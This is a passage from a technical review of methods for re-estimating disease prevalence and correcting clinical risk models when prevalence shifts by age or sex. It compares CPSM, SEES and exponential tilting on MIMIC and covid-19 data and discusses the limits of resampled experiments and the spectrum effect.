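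With two groups, the regression has one coefficient for each prevalence it must fit, so the M-step averages the corrected risks within each group. CPSM is then the same as running EM separately in each group, unless the regression includes a penalty on large coefficients. The MIMIC experiments of Teisseyre and Mielniczuk used two groups, split either by sex or by age above or below 60. Without a penalty, the regression makes a difference only when there are more groups than coefficients.

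Teisseyre and Mielniczuk prove that the likelihood of the target patients' recorded features never falls from one round to the next. The proof splits the log-likelihood into two parts and shows that neither can fall. The first is the average log-likelihood the data would have if the diagnoses followed the current corrected risks, which the M-step maximises. The second measures how badly the new risks would predict diagnoses drawn from the current ones. The current risks predict those diagnoses at least as well as any others would, so changing the risks cannot lower this part.

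If the coefficients stay within a bounded range, CPSM approaches a point where the likelihood is flat, but this may be a local maximum rather than the best possible answer. Separate age groups avoid this problem, because the likelihood in each group is concave in its prevalence. A regression on age in years is not guaranteed to avoid it, so it is sensible to start from several values and compare the results. The proof also treats the source posterior as exactly known, and the likelihood can rise steadily even if the within-group assumption is false.

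Any model that outputs probabilities can supply the posterior. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk mainly use logistic regression. They prove that it has the right form if the features are normally distributed with the same spread in the sick and the healthy, and if the feature averages change linearly with z, at the same rate in both groups. Real records may well violate these conditions, and any resulting error in the posterior carries over into the estimated prevalence, as in ordinary EM.

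### SEES

Chen and colleagues designed SEES to estimate how much a model's accuracy has changed, but it also gives the target prevalences. SEES weights each source patient by how common that kind of patient is in the target relative to the source. The weight can depend only on the diagnosis and a few features, because under sparse joint shift everything else stays the same. If age is the only shifted feature in the 30% example, the correct weights are as follows.

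| | Share of source patients | Share of target patients | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, sick | 10% | 5% | 0.50 |
| Young, healthy | 40% | 45% | 1.13 |
| Old, sick | 20% | 25% | 1.25 |
| Old, healthy | 30% | 25% | 0.83 |

The third column is unknown, so SEES has to estimate the weights. It searches for weights that make the features of the source patients resemble those of the target patients. In the source, the model flags 22% of the young and 40% of the old. The weights in the table change these figures to 13.5% and 45%, matching the target. Adding up the weighted source diagnoses then gives a prevalence of 10% in the young and 50% in the old.

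In SEES-d, the version for discrete features, the user specifies how many features may shift, but not which ones. SEES-d tries every set of that size, finds the best weights for each by linear regression, and keeps the set with the closest match. Comparing all features at once would be impractical, so it compares small sets of them together with the model's predictions. The number of candidates still grows quickly with set size. For a record with 308 features, there are 308 candidates if one feature shifts, 47,278 if two do, and about 4.8 million if three do.

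SEES-c, the version for continuous features, replaces the search with a single optimisation that includes a sparsity term, and selects the features that contribute most to the weights. It builds the weights from functions that the user chooses. In the simplest option Chen and colleagues describe, each weight is a sum of the features multiplied by non-negative coefficients, so no weight can fall as age rises. The weight for healthy patients in the table does fall with age, but entering age in bands avoids this restriction.

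Chen and colleagues prove that, with large enough samples, SEES-d finds the correct features with high probability if the shift involves the specified number of features and the model's predictions separate the diagnoses well enough. Tasche objects that when such assumptions are in doubt, a closer match to the target does not show that SEES has found the right features, because covariate shift could match any target exactly. It allows the mix of features to change freely while the risk for given features stays the same. Tasche also notes that SEES-d scores candidate sets on different groups of features, so the scores are not strictly comparable and the search may miss the best set.

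This flexibility is a disadvantage when the shift is simple. Chen and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 records each from datasets on bank customers, covid-19 tests and credit. When only the label had shifted, both versions of SEES estimated the change in accuracy slightly less well than the confusion-matrix estimator, which assumes label shift. As one, two and then three features shifted along with the label, SEES's error often grew, because it had more weights to estimate from the same number of records. In a test with three shifted features, setting SEES to assume any number from two to five did little harm.

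SEES-d was also less stable than SEES-c in 200 repetitions of one covid-19 experiment. The reported variances correspond to standard deviations of about 5.7 percentage points for SEES-d, 1.7 for the confusion-matrix estimator and 0.4 for SEES-c. The SEES-d figure is more than a third of the 15.5-point fall in accuracy that Chen and colleagues were trying to estimate, though they call the variance of every method small.

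### Exponential tilting

Cheng and colleagues proposed a method in 2025 that lies between CPSM and SEES. Like SEES, it estimates weights for combinations of diagnosis and subgroup, but the user names the conditioning variable and the weights follow a formula:

weight for diagnosis y and age z = exp(α_y + β_y × z)

The sick and the healthy each have their own α and β. Dividing the weight for the sick by the weight for the healthy shows how much a patient's log odds change between source and target:

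change in log odds = (α₁ − α₀) + (β₁ − β₀) × z

If both β coefficients are zero, the change is the same for everyone and the model reduces to label shift. Penalizing these coefficients could therefore pull the estimates towards a pooled correction when the data are too sparse for separate ones.

With two age groups, the formula can produce any weights in the SEES table, so it adds no assumption. With age in years, it makes a stronger assumption than CPSM because it restricts how the age distribution may change among the sick and among the healthy. CPSM models only the prevalence at each age and lets the age distribution change in any way. If a hospital closed its maternity ward and lost many patients in their twenties and thirties, CPSM could account for the gap, but a tilt that rises or falls steadily with age could not.

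The method first fits an ordinary logistic regression for the source posterior. It then chooses the α and β coefficients that best predict from a record's features whether it comes from the source or the target. The hospital can then estimate prevalence either by weighting the source diagnoses or by averaging the corrected risks of target patients.

The formula also relaxes the requirement that the features distinguish sick from healthy patients in every subgroup. Cheng and colleagues show that with one conditioning variable, the features need to do so at only two of its values, because two points determine a line. If symptoms distinguished sick from healthy patients at ages 30 and 60 but not at 85, the method would still estimate prevalence among 85-year-olds. That estimate would be an extrapolation, and the features of the 85-year-olds could not show that it was wrong.

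Cheng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated shift far larger than most hospitals would see. Prevalence fell from 80% to 17% in one group and rose from 20% to 75% in the other, while overall prevalence fell from 50% to 40%. With 500 source and 500 target records, the root mean squared error in estimated overall prevalence was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for an ideal method that used the target diagnoses. With 2,000 of each, the errors were 2.1 and 1.1 points. In this simulation, 2,000 unlabelled target records gave about the same accuracy as 500 labelled ones. The uncorrected model had an error of about 11 points at both sample sizes.

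With the smaller samples, the corrected risks classified 84.2% of target cases correctly, compared with 53.5% for the uncorrected model and 85.3% for the ideal one. The test conditions were favourable because the simulated shift met the method's assumptions exactly and the regression for the source posterior had the right form. The other test used photographs of birds that researchers had pasted onto land and water backgrounds, not medical records.

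### What each method requires

Teisseyre and Mielniczuk timed CPSM and SEES on MIMIC data with 33,166 patients and 308 features. The times in the table are averages of five runs and include training the prediction model.

| Method | What the user must choose in advance | Seconds with logistic regression | Seconds with a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Nothing | 0.12 | 158 |
| Pooled EM | Nothing | 0.12 | 159 |
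| Separate estimates | Subgroups | Not timed | Not timed |
| CPSM | Conditioning variable, and how prevalence varies with it | 91 | 248 |
| SEES | Number of features that may shift, or the functions that form the weights | 429 | 645 |
| Exponential tilting for group-label shift | Conditioning variable, and how the weights vary with it | Not timed | Not timed |

CPSM added about 90 seconds whichever prediction model it corrected, because it refits its regression in each of 500 rounds. With only two groups, averaging the risks within each group could replace the regression, and would presumably take little more time than pooled EM. SEES added seven to eight minutes. All of these methods are fast enough for a hospital that updates its correction once a month, so computing time is a poor reason to choose between them.

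The hospital's prior knowledge matters more. CPSM and exponential tilting give wrong answers if the user names the wrong conditioning variable. SEES can search for the variable, but it requires a stricter identification condition, its estimates vary more, and it may select the wrong feature. If doctors already have good reason to suspect age, the user can name it instead of searching.

### The cost of splitting the data

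Separate estimates remove the bias of a pooled estimate, but each one rests on fewer patients. Suppose there are 500 young and 500 old target patients in the 30% example. The formula for the standard error in the section on label shift gives

young: √(0.135 × 0.865 / 500) / 0.85 = 1.8 percentage points

old: √(0.45 × 0.55 / 500) / 0.50 = 4.4 percentage points

The estimate for older patients is less precise mainly because sensitivity exceeds the false positive rate by only 0.50 in that group, compared with 0.85 in younger patients. If the hospital knew all the diagnoses, the standard errors would be 1.3 and 2.2 points.

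These figures assume that the source error rates are exact. If the hospital measured them on 500 source patients in each group, 100 of the young and 200 of the old would be sick. Uncertainty in the error rates would then raise the standard errors to about 2.2 and 6.0 points. Adding more target patients would not reduce the error that comes from the source rates.

Estimating prevalence separately in each subgroup is still worthwhile here. The pooled correction in the previous section implied a prevalence of 18% in the young and 37% in the old, so it missed by 8 and 13 points. The separate estimates would usually come much closer. Even if the estimate for the old were one standard error too low, at 44%, an old patient with a predicted risk of 0.40 would get a corrected risk of 0.44, which is closer to the true 0.50 than the pooled correction's 0.37.

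Choosing between pooled and separate estimates involves a bias-variance tradeoff. The variance of the pooled estimate falls as the total sample grows, but its bias remains. The separate estimates avoid this bias but vary more. If the prevalence odds had changed by the same factor in both groups, pooling would have introduced no bias and splitting would only have added noise. With samples of this size, splitting is more accurate for the old group if the pooled correction would miss the true prevalence there by more than roughly five or six percentage points.

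The balance changes as the number of groups increases. The table shows results for the same 1,000 target patients split into more groups of equal size, again with exact source error rates. Every group is assumed to resemble either the young or the old group in the example.

| Number of groups | Patients in each | Standard error if like the young (points) | Standard error if like the old (points) |
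|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 250 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.0 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 50 | 5.7 | 14.1 |

Splitting patients by sex and ten age bands makes 20 groups. A group of 50 patients with a true prevalence of 10% has about a 3% chance of producing a negative estimate, which happens when the model flags no more than two of them. Among ten such groups, the chance of at least one negative estimate is about one in four. The source groups also become small. If only 5% of young source patients are sick, a band of 100 contains about five sick patients, which is far too few to measure sensitivity.

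### Why a regression on age may do better

A regression uses every patient to estimate a few coefficients, so the estimate for each age also draws on patients of other ages. Suppose there are ten equally spaced age bands, and separate estimates of the log odds of prevalence have the same standard error in each. If the true log odds lie on a straight line, the fitted line's standard error is about a third of a single band's in the middle of the age range and about three fifths at either end. Without a regression, the middle bands would need nearly ten times as many patients to reach the same precision.

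A regression on exact age also avoids arbitrary boundaries. With separate bands for people in their sixties and seventies, two otherwise identical patients aged 69 and 70 could get very different corrections, partly by chance. Wider bands reduce the noise, but a band from 60 to 90 would apply the same correction at every age, even though prevalence may have changed by very different amounts across that range.

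The regression works well only if it has the right shape. If a new vaccine became available to everyone over 65, prevalence might drop sharply at that age and stay the same below it. A straight line would spread the drop across all ages, wrongly lowering the risks of people in their fifties. Adding a term for being over 65 would fix this, but only if someone knew about the vaccine. Adding many such terms to cover every possibility would bring back the high variance of estimating each age band separately.

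### Groups with no sick patients in the source

Ying, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation*, study the extreme case of a small group, where the source data contain no patients with one combination of diagnosis and subgroup. They say this can happen in healthcare because of restrictive inclusion criteria or changes in clinical practice. For example, a hospital's training data might include no young patients with the disease. The source model would then give all young patients a risk of zero, and the odds correction would leave that risk at zero whatever the new prevalence.

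Ying and colleagues show that the hospital can still calculate the risk if it knows what share of its young target patients are healthy. It can estimate from the source data how common a given set of features is among healthy young people. It then subtracts the number of healthy patients expected to have those features from the total number observed with them, which leaves the number who are sick. In the 30% example, the model flags 5% of healthy young patients but 13.5% of all young target patients. If 90% of the young target patients are healthy, they account for 4.5 of the 13.5 percentage points. The other 9 points are sick patients, who make up two thirds of those flagged.

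The 90% is hard to estimate. The source has no sick young patients, so the hospital does not know the model's sensitivity in that group. Given the share of young patients flagged, the prevalence would be 8.9% if the sensitivity is 1 and 18.9% if it is 0.5. Ying and colleagues estimate the proportions by matching the feature distributions of the source and the target, but the target features alone set only a minimum for the prevalence among the young. To get a single figure, the hospital has to assume something about the sick young patients missing from the source, such as that some combinations of features occur only in healthy people.

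## Error by shift strength and by conditioning variable

If the within-group assumption holds, the correction formula is exact for a prevalence change of any size. In practice the error also depends on the sample, the prediction model and how well the features separate sick patients from healthy ones, so researchers have to measure it. The most detailed measurements on patient data come from the MIMIC experiment of Teisseyre and Mielniczuk. Besides balanced accuracy, they report what they call approximation error, the average gap between the risk a method gives each target patient and the risk from a model trained on the target diagnoses.

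### The design of the MIMIC experiment

The data covered 33,166 adults in intensive care and came from an earlier release of the Boston database described in the first section. Diagnostic codes identified four disease groups: chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, 7% of patients), diabetes (14%), kidney disease (38%) and disorders of fluids and electrolytes (37%). Most of the 308 features were laboratory readings. The rest included nursing scores, such as one for the risk of pressure ulcers, and administrative details such as age and marital status.

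Teisseyre and Mielniczuk created the shifts by resampling these patients, grouped by age in one set of runs and by sex in the other. In the source data, the disease had the same prevalence, a, in both groups, with a set to 5%, 10% or 20%. This low prevalence was meant to resemble records from before an outbreak. In the target data, prevalence rose to a + k in one group (patients over 60 or men) and stayed at a in the other, with k set to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. With a = 5% and k = 0.3, for example, target prevalence was 5% in younger patients and 35% in older ones. Four diseases, three values of a and three of k give 36 settings for each conditioning variable.

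An approximation error of 0.10 means a method's predicted risks differ from the reference model's by ten percentage points on average. Some of that gap would remain even if the method estimated both prevalences perfectly, because the reference model is fitted to a limited sample. In the group whose prevalence did not change, the source model needs no correction, so any gap there comes from differences between the two fitted models.

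The measure also makes it hard to compare results across values of k, because the same error in log odds can produce a larger or smaller error in probability. An error of 0.5 in log odds turns a risk of 5% into 8%, but a risk of 55% into 67%. Raising k moves many patients' risks towards the middle of the scale, where the same mistake about prevalence produces a larger gap in probability.

### Results for COPD

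The table gives the approximation error for COPD with a = 5% and logistic regression as the prediction model. ExTRA is an earlier exponential-tilting method that does not need a named conditioning variable.

| Method | Age, k = 0.3 | Age, k = 0.5 | Age, k = 0.7 | Sex, k = 0.3 | Sex, k = 0.5 | Sex, k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.203 | 0.259 | 0.299 | 0.149 | 0.173 | 0.188 |
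| Pooled confusion matrix | 0.155 | 0.231 | 0.505 | 0.117 | 0.161 | 0.194 |
| Pooled EM | 0.144 | 0.208 | 0.270 | 0.112 | 0.152 | 0.178 |
| ExTRA | 0.172 | 0.227 | 0.256 | 0.131 | 0.173 | 0.176 |
| SEES | 0.190 | 0.203 | 0.221 | 0.148 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| CPSM | 0.093 | 0.101 | 0.106 | 0.074 | 0.073 | 0.087 |

Pooled EM helped less as the shift grew. In the age runs, it removed 29% of the uncorrected error at k = 0.3, 20% at k = 0.5 and 10% at k = 0.7. CPSM removed 54%, 61% and 65% at the same strengths. Its error rose only from 0.093 to 0.106, an increase about as large as the variation between runs. One would expect this pattern if CPSM had found most of the change in each group and the remaining error came mainly from fitting the models.

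The remaining error could easily move a patient across a treatment threshold. If half the target patients were over 60, overall prevalence at k = 0.3 would be 20%, and CPSM's predictions would differ from the reference by nine percentage points on average.

The pooled confusion-matrix estimator did much worse than no correction at k = 0.7 in the age runs, with an error of 0.505 and a standard deviation of 0.161. This is probably because its formula divides by the difference between sensitivity and the false positive rate, which magnifies any error when that difference is small. A logistic regression trained where 5% of patients have COPD will rarely predict a risk above 50%, so if it classifies patients at that cut-off, both rates are close to zero, and so is their difference. The estimator's results varied even more for fluid disorders at a = 5% and k = 0.3, where its error was 0.284 with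 a standard deviation of 0.21.

### When a pooled correction does harm

Pooled EM was also worse than no correction in three of the 36 settings for age, all for COPD, and in about half of the settings for sex. For COPD in the age runs, with a = 10% and k = 0.7, its error was 0.278, compared with 0.258 for the uncorrected model.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose the features say almost nothing about the disease, so that each patient's real risk is the prevalence in that patient's group. Let s be the share of target patients in the group where prevalence rose by k. Without a correction, predictions are right in the other group and too low by k in this one, so the average error is s × k. A pooled correction that used the true overall prevalence would raise everyone's risk by s × k. The unshifted group's risks would then be too high by s × k, and the shifted group's would still be too low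 by (1 − s) × k. The average error is

2 × s × (1 − s) × k

The average error after the pooled correction is smaller than the uncorrected error, s × k, only if s, the share of patients in the shifted group, is more than one half. With k = 0.7 and 60% of patients in the shifted group, the correction would lower the average error from 0.42 to 0.34. With 40% in that group, the correction would raise the error from 0.28 to 0.34.

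Real features carry some information, so the pooled correction does less harm than this. Still, a hospital that applies a pooled correction after an outbreak among a minority of its patients may make its predictions worse on average, even if it knows the new overall prevalence exactly.

### Other diseases and source prevalences

CPSM had the smallest error in all 24 age settings with a source prevalence of 5% or 10%. At 20%, SEES had the smallest error in nine of 12 settings. The next table shows results for source prevalences of 5% and 20%, again for age and logistic regression, at k = 0.7.

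| Disease | a | No correction | Pooled EM | SEES | CPSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPD | 5% | 0.299 | 0.270 | 0.221 | 0.106 |
| COPD | 20% | 0.254 | 0.283 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| Diabetes | 5% | 0.343 | 0.266 | 0.178 | 0.098 |
| Diabetes | 20% | 0.260 | 0.247 | 0.036 | 0.048 |
| Kidney disease | 5% | 0.292 | 0.195 | 0.130 | 0.054 |
| Kidney disease | 20% | 0.200 | 0.183 | 0.038 | 0.032 |
| Fluid disorders | 5% | 0.372 | 0.291 | 0.325 | 0.144 |
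| Fluid disorders | 20% | 0.292 | 0.281 | 0.047 | 0.065 |

SEES did worst for fluid disorders at a = 5%, where its error of 0.325 was higher than that of pooled EM. One possible explanation is that it has to estimate larger weights when source prevalence is low. If the age mix stays the same, a sick source patient over 60 needs a weight of 0.75 / 0.05 = 15 when prevalence rises from 5% to 75%, but only 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 when it rises from 20% to 90%. At the lower source prevalence, there are fewer such patients and each counts for more, so chance differences among them have a larger effect.

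Every method Teisseyre and Mielniczuk tested became much less effective at a = 5% when a neural network replaced the logistic regression. The table shows the error for COPD in the age runs.

| Method | a = 5%, k = 0.3 | a = 5%, k = 0.5 | a = 5%, k = 0.7 | a = 20%, k = 0.3 | a = 20%, k = 0.5 | a = 20%, k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.236 | 0.283 | 0.309 | 0.151 | 0.188 | 0.215 |
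| Pooled EM | 0.234 | 0.268 | 0.295 | 0.154 | 0.205 | 0.239 |
| SEES | 0.235 | 0.268 | 0.273 | 0.102 | 0.097 | 0.077 |
| CPSM | 0.225 | 0.258 | 0.271 | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.102 |

CPSM still had the smallest error at a = 5%, but it removed only 5% to 12% of the uncorrected error, compared with more than half with logistic regression. Poor calibration is a plausible cause, since CPSM, like ordinary EM, treats the source model's probabilities as correct. In simulations, *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* found that several estimators became less accurate as calibration bias increased, and that their confidence intervals contained the true prevalence less often. A flexible network trained on few sick patients is likely to be overconfident, and Teisseyre and Mielniczuk do not describe recalibrating theirs.

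The reference model may also contribute to the error. In these runs it was a neural network too, and two networks that have each fitted some noise will give individual patients different predictions even if both have the right prevalence. The results for COPD with a = 20% and k = 0.3 suggest that this matters. CPSM's error was higher with the network than with logistic regression (0.128 against 0.055), but so was its balanced accuracy (0.799 against 0.650). Approximation errors are therefore comparable only between correction methods that use the same prediction model.

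### Balanced accuracy and a crude rule

The gains look larger when measured by balanced accuracy. For COPD in the age runs, with a = 5% and logistic regression, CPSM's score rose steadily with k while the uncorrected model's stayed near 0.5. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the calculated score of a rule that flags every patient over 60 and nobody else, assuming half the target patients are over 60.

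| k | No correction | Pooled EM | CPSM | Flag everyone over 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.510 | 0.567 | 0.608 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.509 | 0.612 | 0.675 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.508 | 0.626 | 0.796 | 0.86 |

The crude rule ignores every laboratory value, but if 70% of the target patients were over 60, it would score 0.66, 0.72 and 0.80, at least as well as CPSM in each row. As k rises, being over 60 becomes a strong sign of disease by itself. At k = 0.7, prevalence is 75% in patients over 60 and 5% in the others, so a method that captures this difference will score well even if it has learned little else. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk attribute the rise in accuracy to the growing difference between the source and target prevalences given age.

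The improvement from pooled EM, from 0.508 to 0.626, must come entirely from where the cut-off falls, because a pooled correction leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. According to the paper, each method flags patients whose risk exceeds its own estimate of overall prevalence. But the uncorrected model's scores seem more consistent with a fixed 50% cut-off, which few patients would reach at a source prevalence of 5%. They also rise with source prevalence, as they would under a fixed cut-off, from 0.51 at 5% to 0.58 at 20% when k = 0.3. Even if this explanation is wrong, a hospital could have obtained the same gain by lowering the cut-off of its old model.

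### Error in the estimated prevalence

Few studies report the prevalence error within groups directly. The closest is by Asiaee and Aryan, who ran EM and the confusion-matrix estimator separately in each of two simulated groups. The error in estimated prevalence was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of target patients. With at least 500 unlabelled patients per group, the rest of the procedure gave nearly identical results with either estimator. The experiment varied the sample size but not the size of the shift.

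For a hospital that simply counts flagged patients, *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) derives how the error depends on the true prevalence. The absolute error follows a V shape:

error = |false positive rate × (1 − prevalence) − (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence|

With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, false positives and missed cases cancel at a prevalence of one third, so the share of patients flagged equals the prevalence. The error is seven percentage points at a prevalence of 10% and five at 50%. A larger shift can therefore reduce the error if it moves prevalence closer to one third. The model may have different error rates in separate age groups, so the prevalence at which the errors cancel may also differ between groups.

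Averaging the predicted risks of a calibrated model gives an error that is lowest at the source prevalence and does grow in proportion to the shift in either direction. The next table compares this average with the confusion-matrix estimator for a group like the over-60s in the MIMIC runs, with a source prevalence of 5%. The calculations assume the same test, 500 target patients, exactly known error rates and no change in the distribution of features given diagnosis.

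| k | True prevalence | Average uncorrected risk | Error (points) | Standard error of the confusion-matrix estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 35% | 11% | 24 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 15% | 40 | 3.2 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 19% | 56 | 3.1 |

When the shift goes from weak to strong, the uncorrected error more than doubles, but the error of a separate estimate for the group barely changes. This agrees with the COPD runs, where CPSM's errors are nearly flat. A strong shift is an easy case for a conditional method because there is much more bias to remove and the sampling error is about the same as for a weak shift.

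### A simulated outbreak in Israeli covid-19 data

Chen and colleagues tested SEES on a similar shift using Israeli government records of people tested for covid-19 in January 2022. In the source, 40% of both younger and older people tested positive. In the target, they raised the rate to 50% among the younger and 80% among the older, to imitate a new variant that affected older people more. They then used each method to estimate how much a model's accuracy had fallen, without using the target test results.

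| Method | Assumption | Estimated fall in accuracy (points) | Mean squared error of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | | 15.5 | |
| SEES-d | Label and a few features shift | 16.7 | 0.002 |
| SEES-c | Label and a few features shift | 18.4 | 0.003 |
| Confusion matrix | Label shift | 26.3 | 0.144 |
| KLIEP | Covariate shift | 1.6 | 0.573 |

SEES-d also identified age as the shifted feature. This was not obvious from the records, because the age distribution had stayed the same while the distributions of most other features had changed.

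Chen and colleagues do not report the prevalence error for this case, but the error in the weights gives a rough idea of it. If the two age groups were equally large, overall prevalence in the target was 65%. Even with exactly that figure, a pooled correction would have given weights with a mean squared error of about 0.1, because it ignores the difference between the groups. The reported error of 0.144 implies that the confusion-matrix estimator also missed the overall prevalence, by roughly ten percentage points. Since the estimator overestimated the fall in accuracy, its prevalence estimate was probably near 75%. This is the bias of a pooled estimate described earlier, and it is large enough here to matter in practice.

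The SEES-d result is less precise than it appears in the table. Its estimate varied so much over the 200 repetitions that coming within 1.2 points of the true value was partly luck. The confusion-matrix estimator varied much less, so its error of nearly 11 points was systematic.

### What resampled data cannot test

In the MIMIC and covid-19 experiments, the researchers sampled patients by diagnosis and group. Sick patients over 60, for example, came from the same pool in the source and the target, so their features had the same distribution apart from chance. This made the key assumption, p(x | y, z) = q(x | y, z), true by construction. The experiments show how well the methods work when the assumption holds, but not whether it holds in hospitals or how much a violation would hurt their performance. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk list robustness to small violations as a question for future work.

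Real increases in prevalence often bring new kinds of patients, for example when doctors start recording milder cases, and resampling the existing cases would not produce them. A new covid-19 variant might cause different symptoms as well as more infections among older people, but every record in the Israeli data came from the same month.

Resampling one database also keeps its definitions of disease fixed. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) compared groups of patients for whom the definitions differed, because one molecular subtype of tumour could not occur under the target's labelling standard. The researchers found that the prevalence estimation and detection procedures they tested did not reveal this, and concluded that the information had to come from the data's documentation.

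The MIMIC shifts were also far larger than most hospitals will see. Even the mildest, from 20% to 50%, multiplied the odds of disease in the shifted group by 4, and the strongest, from 5% to 75%, multiplied them by 57. At the German community hospital, the odds of recorded delirium rose by a factor of only 1.7. With small shifts, the extra noise from estimating two prevalences could outweigh the bias that conditioning removes, and the MIMIC results don't show how small a shift must be for that to happen.

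The MIMIC runs also do not isolate the effect of a within-group shift. Prevalence rose in one group and never fell in the other, so a larger k also meant a higher overall prevalence. If half the patients were over 60, overall prevalence at a = 5% would rise to 20%, 30% and 40% as k increased. The runs did not include the example in which prevalence falls among the young and rises among the old, leaving the total unchanged.

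Teisseyre and Mielniczuk did test shifts that left overall prevalence unchanged, using simulated data. Each person had five conditioning variables and ten other features. In the source, everyone had a 5% risk regardless of the conditioning variables. In the target, the log odds of disease rose by k for each unit of each conditioning variable, so k here is a slope, not a difference in prevalence. A constant set the target's overall prevalence to 5%, 30%, 50% or 80%. With k = 0 and an overall prevalence of 5%, nothing had shifted and all methods performed about equally. With k above zero, CPSM and SEES did better than the pooled corrections, even when overall prevalence stayed at 5%. With k = 5, CPSM also did better than the other methods at every sample size tested.

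These simulated shifts were extreme too. In the version with yes-or-no variables, k = 5 multiplied the odds of disease by 148 for each additional "yes". At an overall prevalence of 5%, about 95% of people with five yeses would have the disease, compared with about one in eight of those with four and almost nobody with three or fewer. Within each diagnosis group, the features also followed exactly the distribution for which logistic regression is the right model.

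The comparison between CPSM and SEES was also uneven because the researchers gave CPSM the variable that had shifted, while SEES had to find it among 308 features. CPSM's smaller errors at low source prevalence reflect both this extra information and the quality of the method. The researchers never ran CPSM with the wrong variable, which is the mistake a hospital is most likely to make.

For the same reason, the results do not show whether age or sex is the better conditioning variable. CPSM's errors for COPD were smaller in the sex runs (0.073 to 0.087) than in the age runs (0.093 to 0.106), but the uncorrected errors were also smaller in the sex runs, for every disease and every shift strength. CPSM removed a larger share of the error in the age runs (54% to 65%) than in the sex runs (50% to 58%). The shifts and group sizes differed between the two sets of runs, and in each set CPSM conditioned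 on the variable that had actually shifted.

To compare age and sex as conditioning variables, researchers would have to impose one shift and correct it separately with each. If the shift were by age, and men and women in the target had similar ages, prevalence would rise by about the same amount in both sexes. Conditioning on sex would then give both nearly the same correction, and the error would probably be close to that of pooled EM, which reached 0.270 for COPD, rather than to CPSM's 0.106.

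## Choosing the conditioning variable and testing the assumption

The MIMIC experiments supplied the correction with the right conditioning variable and kept the features stable by design. A hospital that conditions on age has to take both on trust. Its argument has four premises:

- Age captures whatever made prevalence change by different amounts in different patients.
- Every age group has enough patients for a usable estimate.
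- Among patients of the same age and diagnosis, the features have the same distribution in the source and the target.
- The source and the target record age in the same way.

Doctors have reason to doubt each of these assumptions, and the stability of the features is the hardest to defend. The examples below all concern one group of older patients. In the source, 40% of the group have the disease. The model has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.2, so it also flags 40% of the group.

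### A cause that age only partly tracks

Age is usually a proxy for another variable. For example, an outbreak in care homes raises prevalence among older patients because more of them live there. Suppose a quarter of older patients live in care homes, but their records do not include this. The outbreak doubles prevalence among residents and does not change it among other older patients. The model also works less well for residents because their other illnesses obscure the signs of this one.

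| | Residents | Other older patients | All older patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity in the source | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate in the source | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Source prevalence | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Target prevalence | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Share flagged in the target | 51% | 39% | 42% |

The estimated prevalence for older patients is (0.42 − 0.20) / 0.50, or 44%, but the true prevalence is 50%. A pooled estimate has the same bias when prevalence shifts by age, except that here the shift differs between groups within one age band. Even with the true figure, the correction would be wrong, because the hospital would multiply every older patient's odds by 1.5, although the odds rose sixfold for residents and not at all for the others.

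However, a hidden cause biases the estimate only if it affects the recorded features other than through the disease. If the model had the same error rates for residents as for everyone else, it would flag 45% of older patients and the estimate would be exactly 50%. The corrected risks would also be right on average for patients with the same record, though a doctor who knew where a patient lived could still estimate that patient's risk more accurately. Age is therefore a safer stand-in for a cause like past exposure to a virus, which may not affect routine blood tests, than for frailty, which affects many of them.

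### Enough patients in each group

If the hospital records care-home residence, it can condition on both age and residence. Tasche's nesting result implies that the extra variable makes the assumption more likely to hold. But with 500 older target patients, only 125 would be residents, and the model's sensitivity exceeds its false positive rate by only 0.2 in that group. Even with exactly known error rates, the standard error of the estimated prevalence would be about four percentage points for the other 375 patients but 22 for the residents, so the hospital would learn almost nothing about the group whose risk had changed.

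Statisticians usually respond to small groups by using a hierarchical model, which pulls their estimates towards the average, but this can go wrong too. In *When Bayes goes bad*, Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) used such a model to estimate how many people in an Australian city had antibodies to the covid-19 virus in late 2020. The estimated prevalence fell as they added more variables. They blame weak regularisation, meaning that the model did not pull the estimates strongly enough. They were adjusting a non-random sample rather than correcting a prediction model, but their result is a warning that extra variables can add bias as well as noise.

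### Disease severity and the spectrum effect

The premise that features stay the same within each age group and diagnosis conflicts with the spectrum effect, in which a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the patients who take it. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain the effect using conditions that doctors define by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as diabetes and blood glucose. Because any measurement has some error, a test mostly misclassifies people close to the cut-off. In a healthier population, more of the people with diabetes are just above the cut-off, so the test misses a larger share of them. In one of their simulations, sensitivity and specificity varied by about 30% as prevalence changed, and the likelihood ratios varied tenfold.

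They also describe a family doctor who is considering a test for a bacterial infection that affects 10% of his patients with upper respiratory symptoms. One study compared infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with people attending an orthopaedic clinic, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. A second study, in the general population, found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. A patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of infection by the first study's figures, but a 50% chance by the second's.

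In this example, the confusion-matrix estimator gives a nearly correct prevalence but far too high a risk for patients who test positive. If the doctor applied it with the hospital figures, the estimated prevalence would be (0.144 − 0.03) / 0.94, or 12%, close to the true 10% because the errors nearly cancel. But the corrected risk after a positive test would be 82% instead of 50%. A hospital that checked only its prevalence estimate would miss this error.

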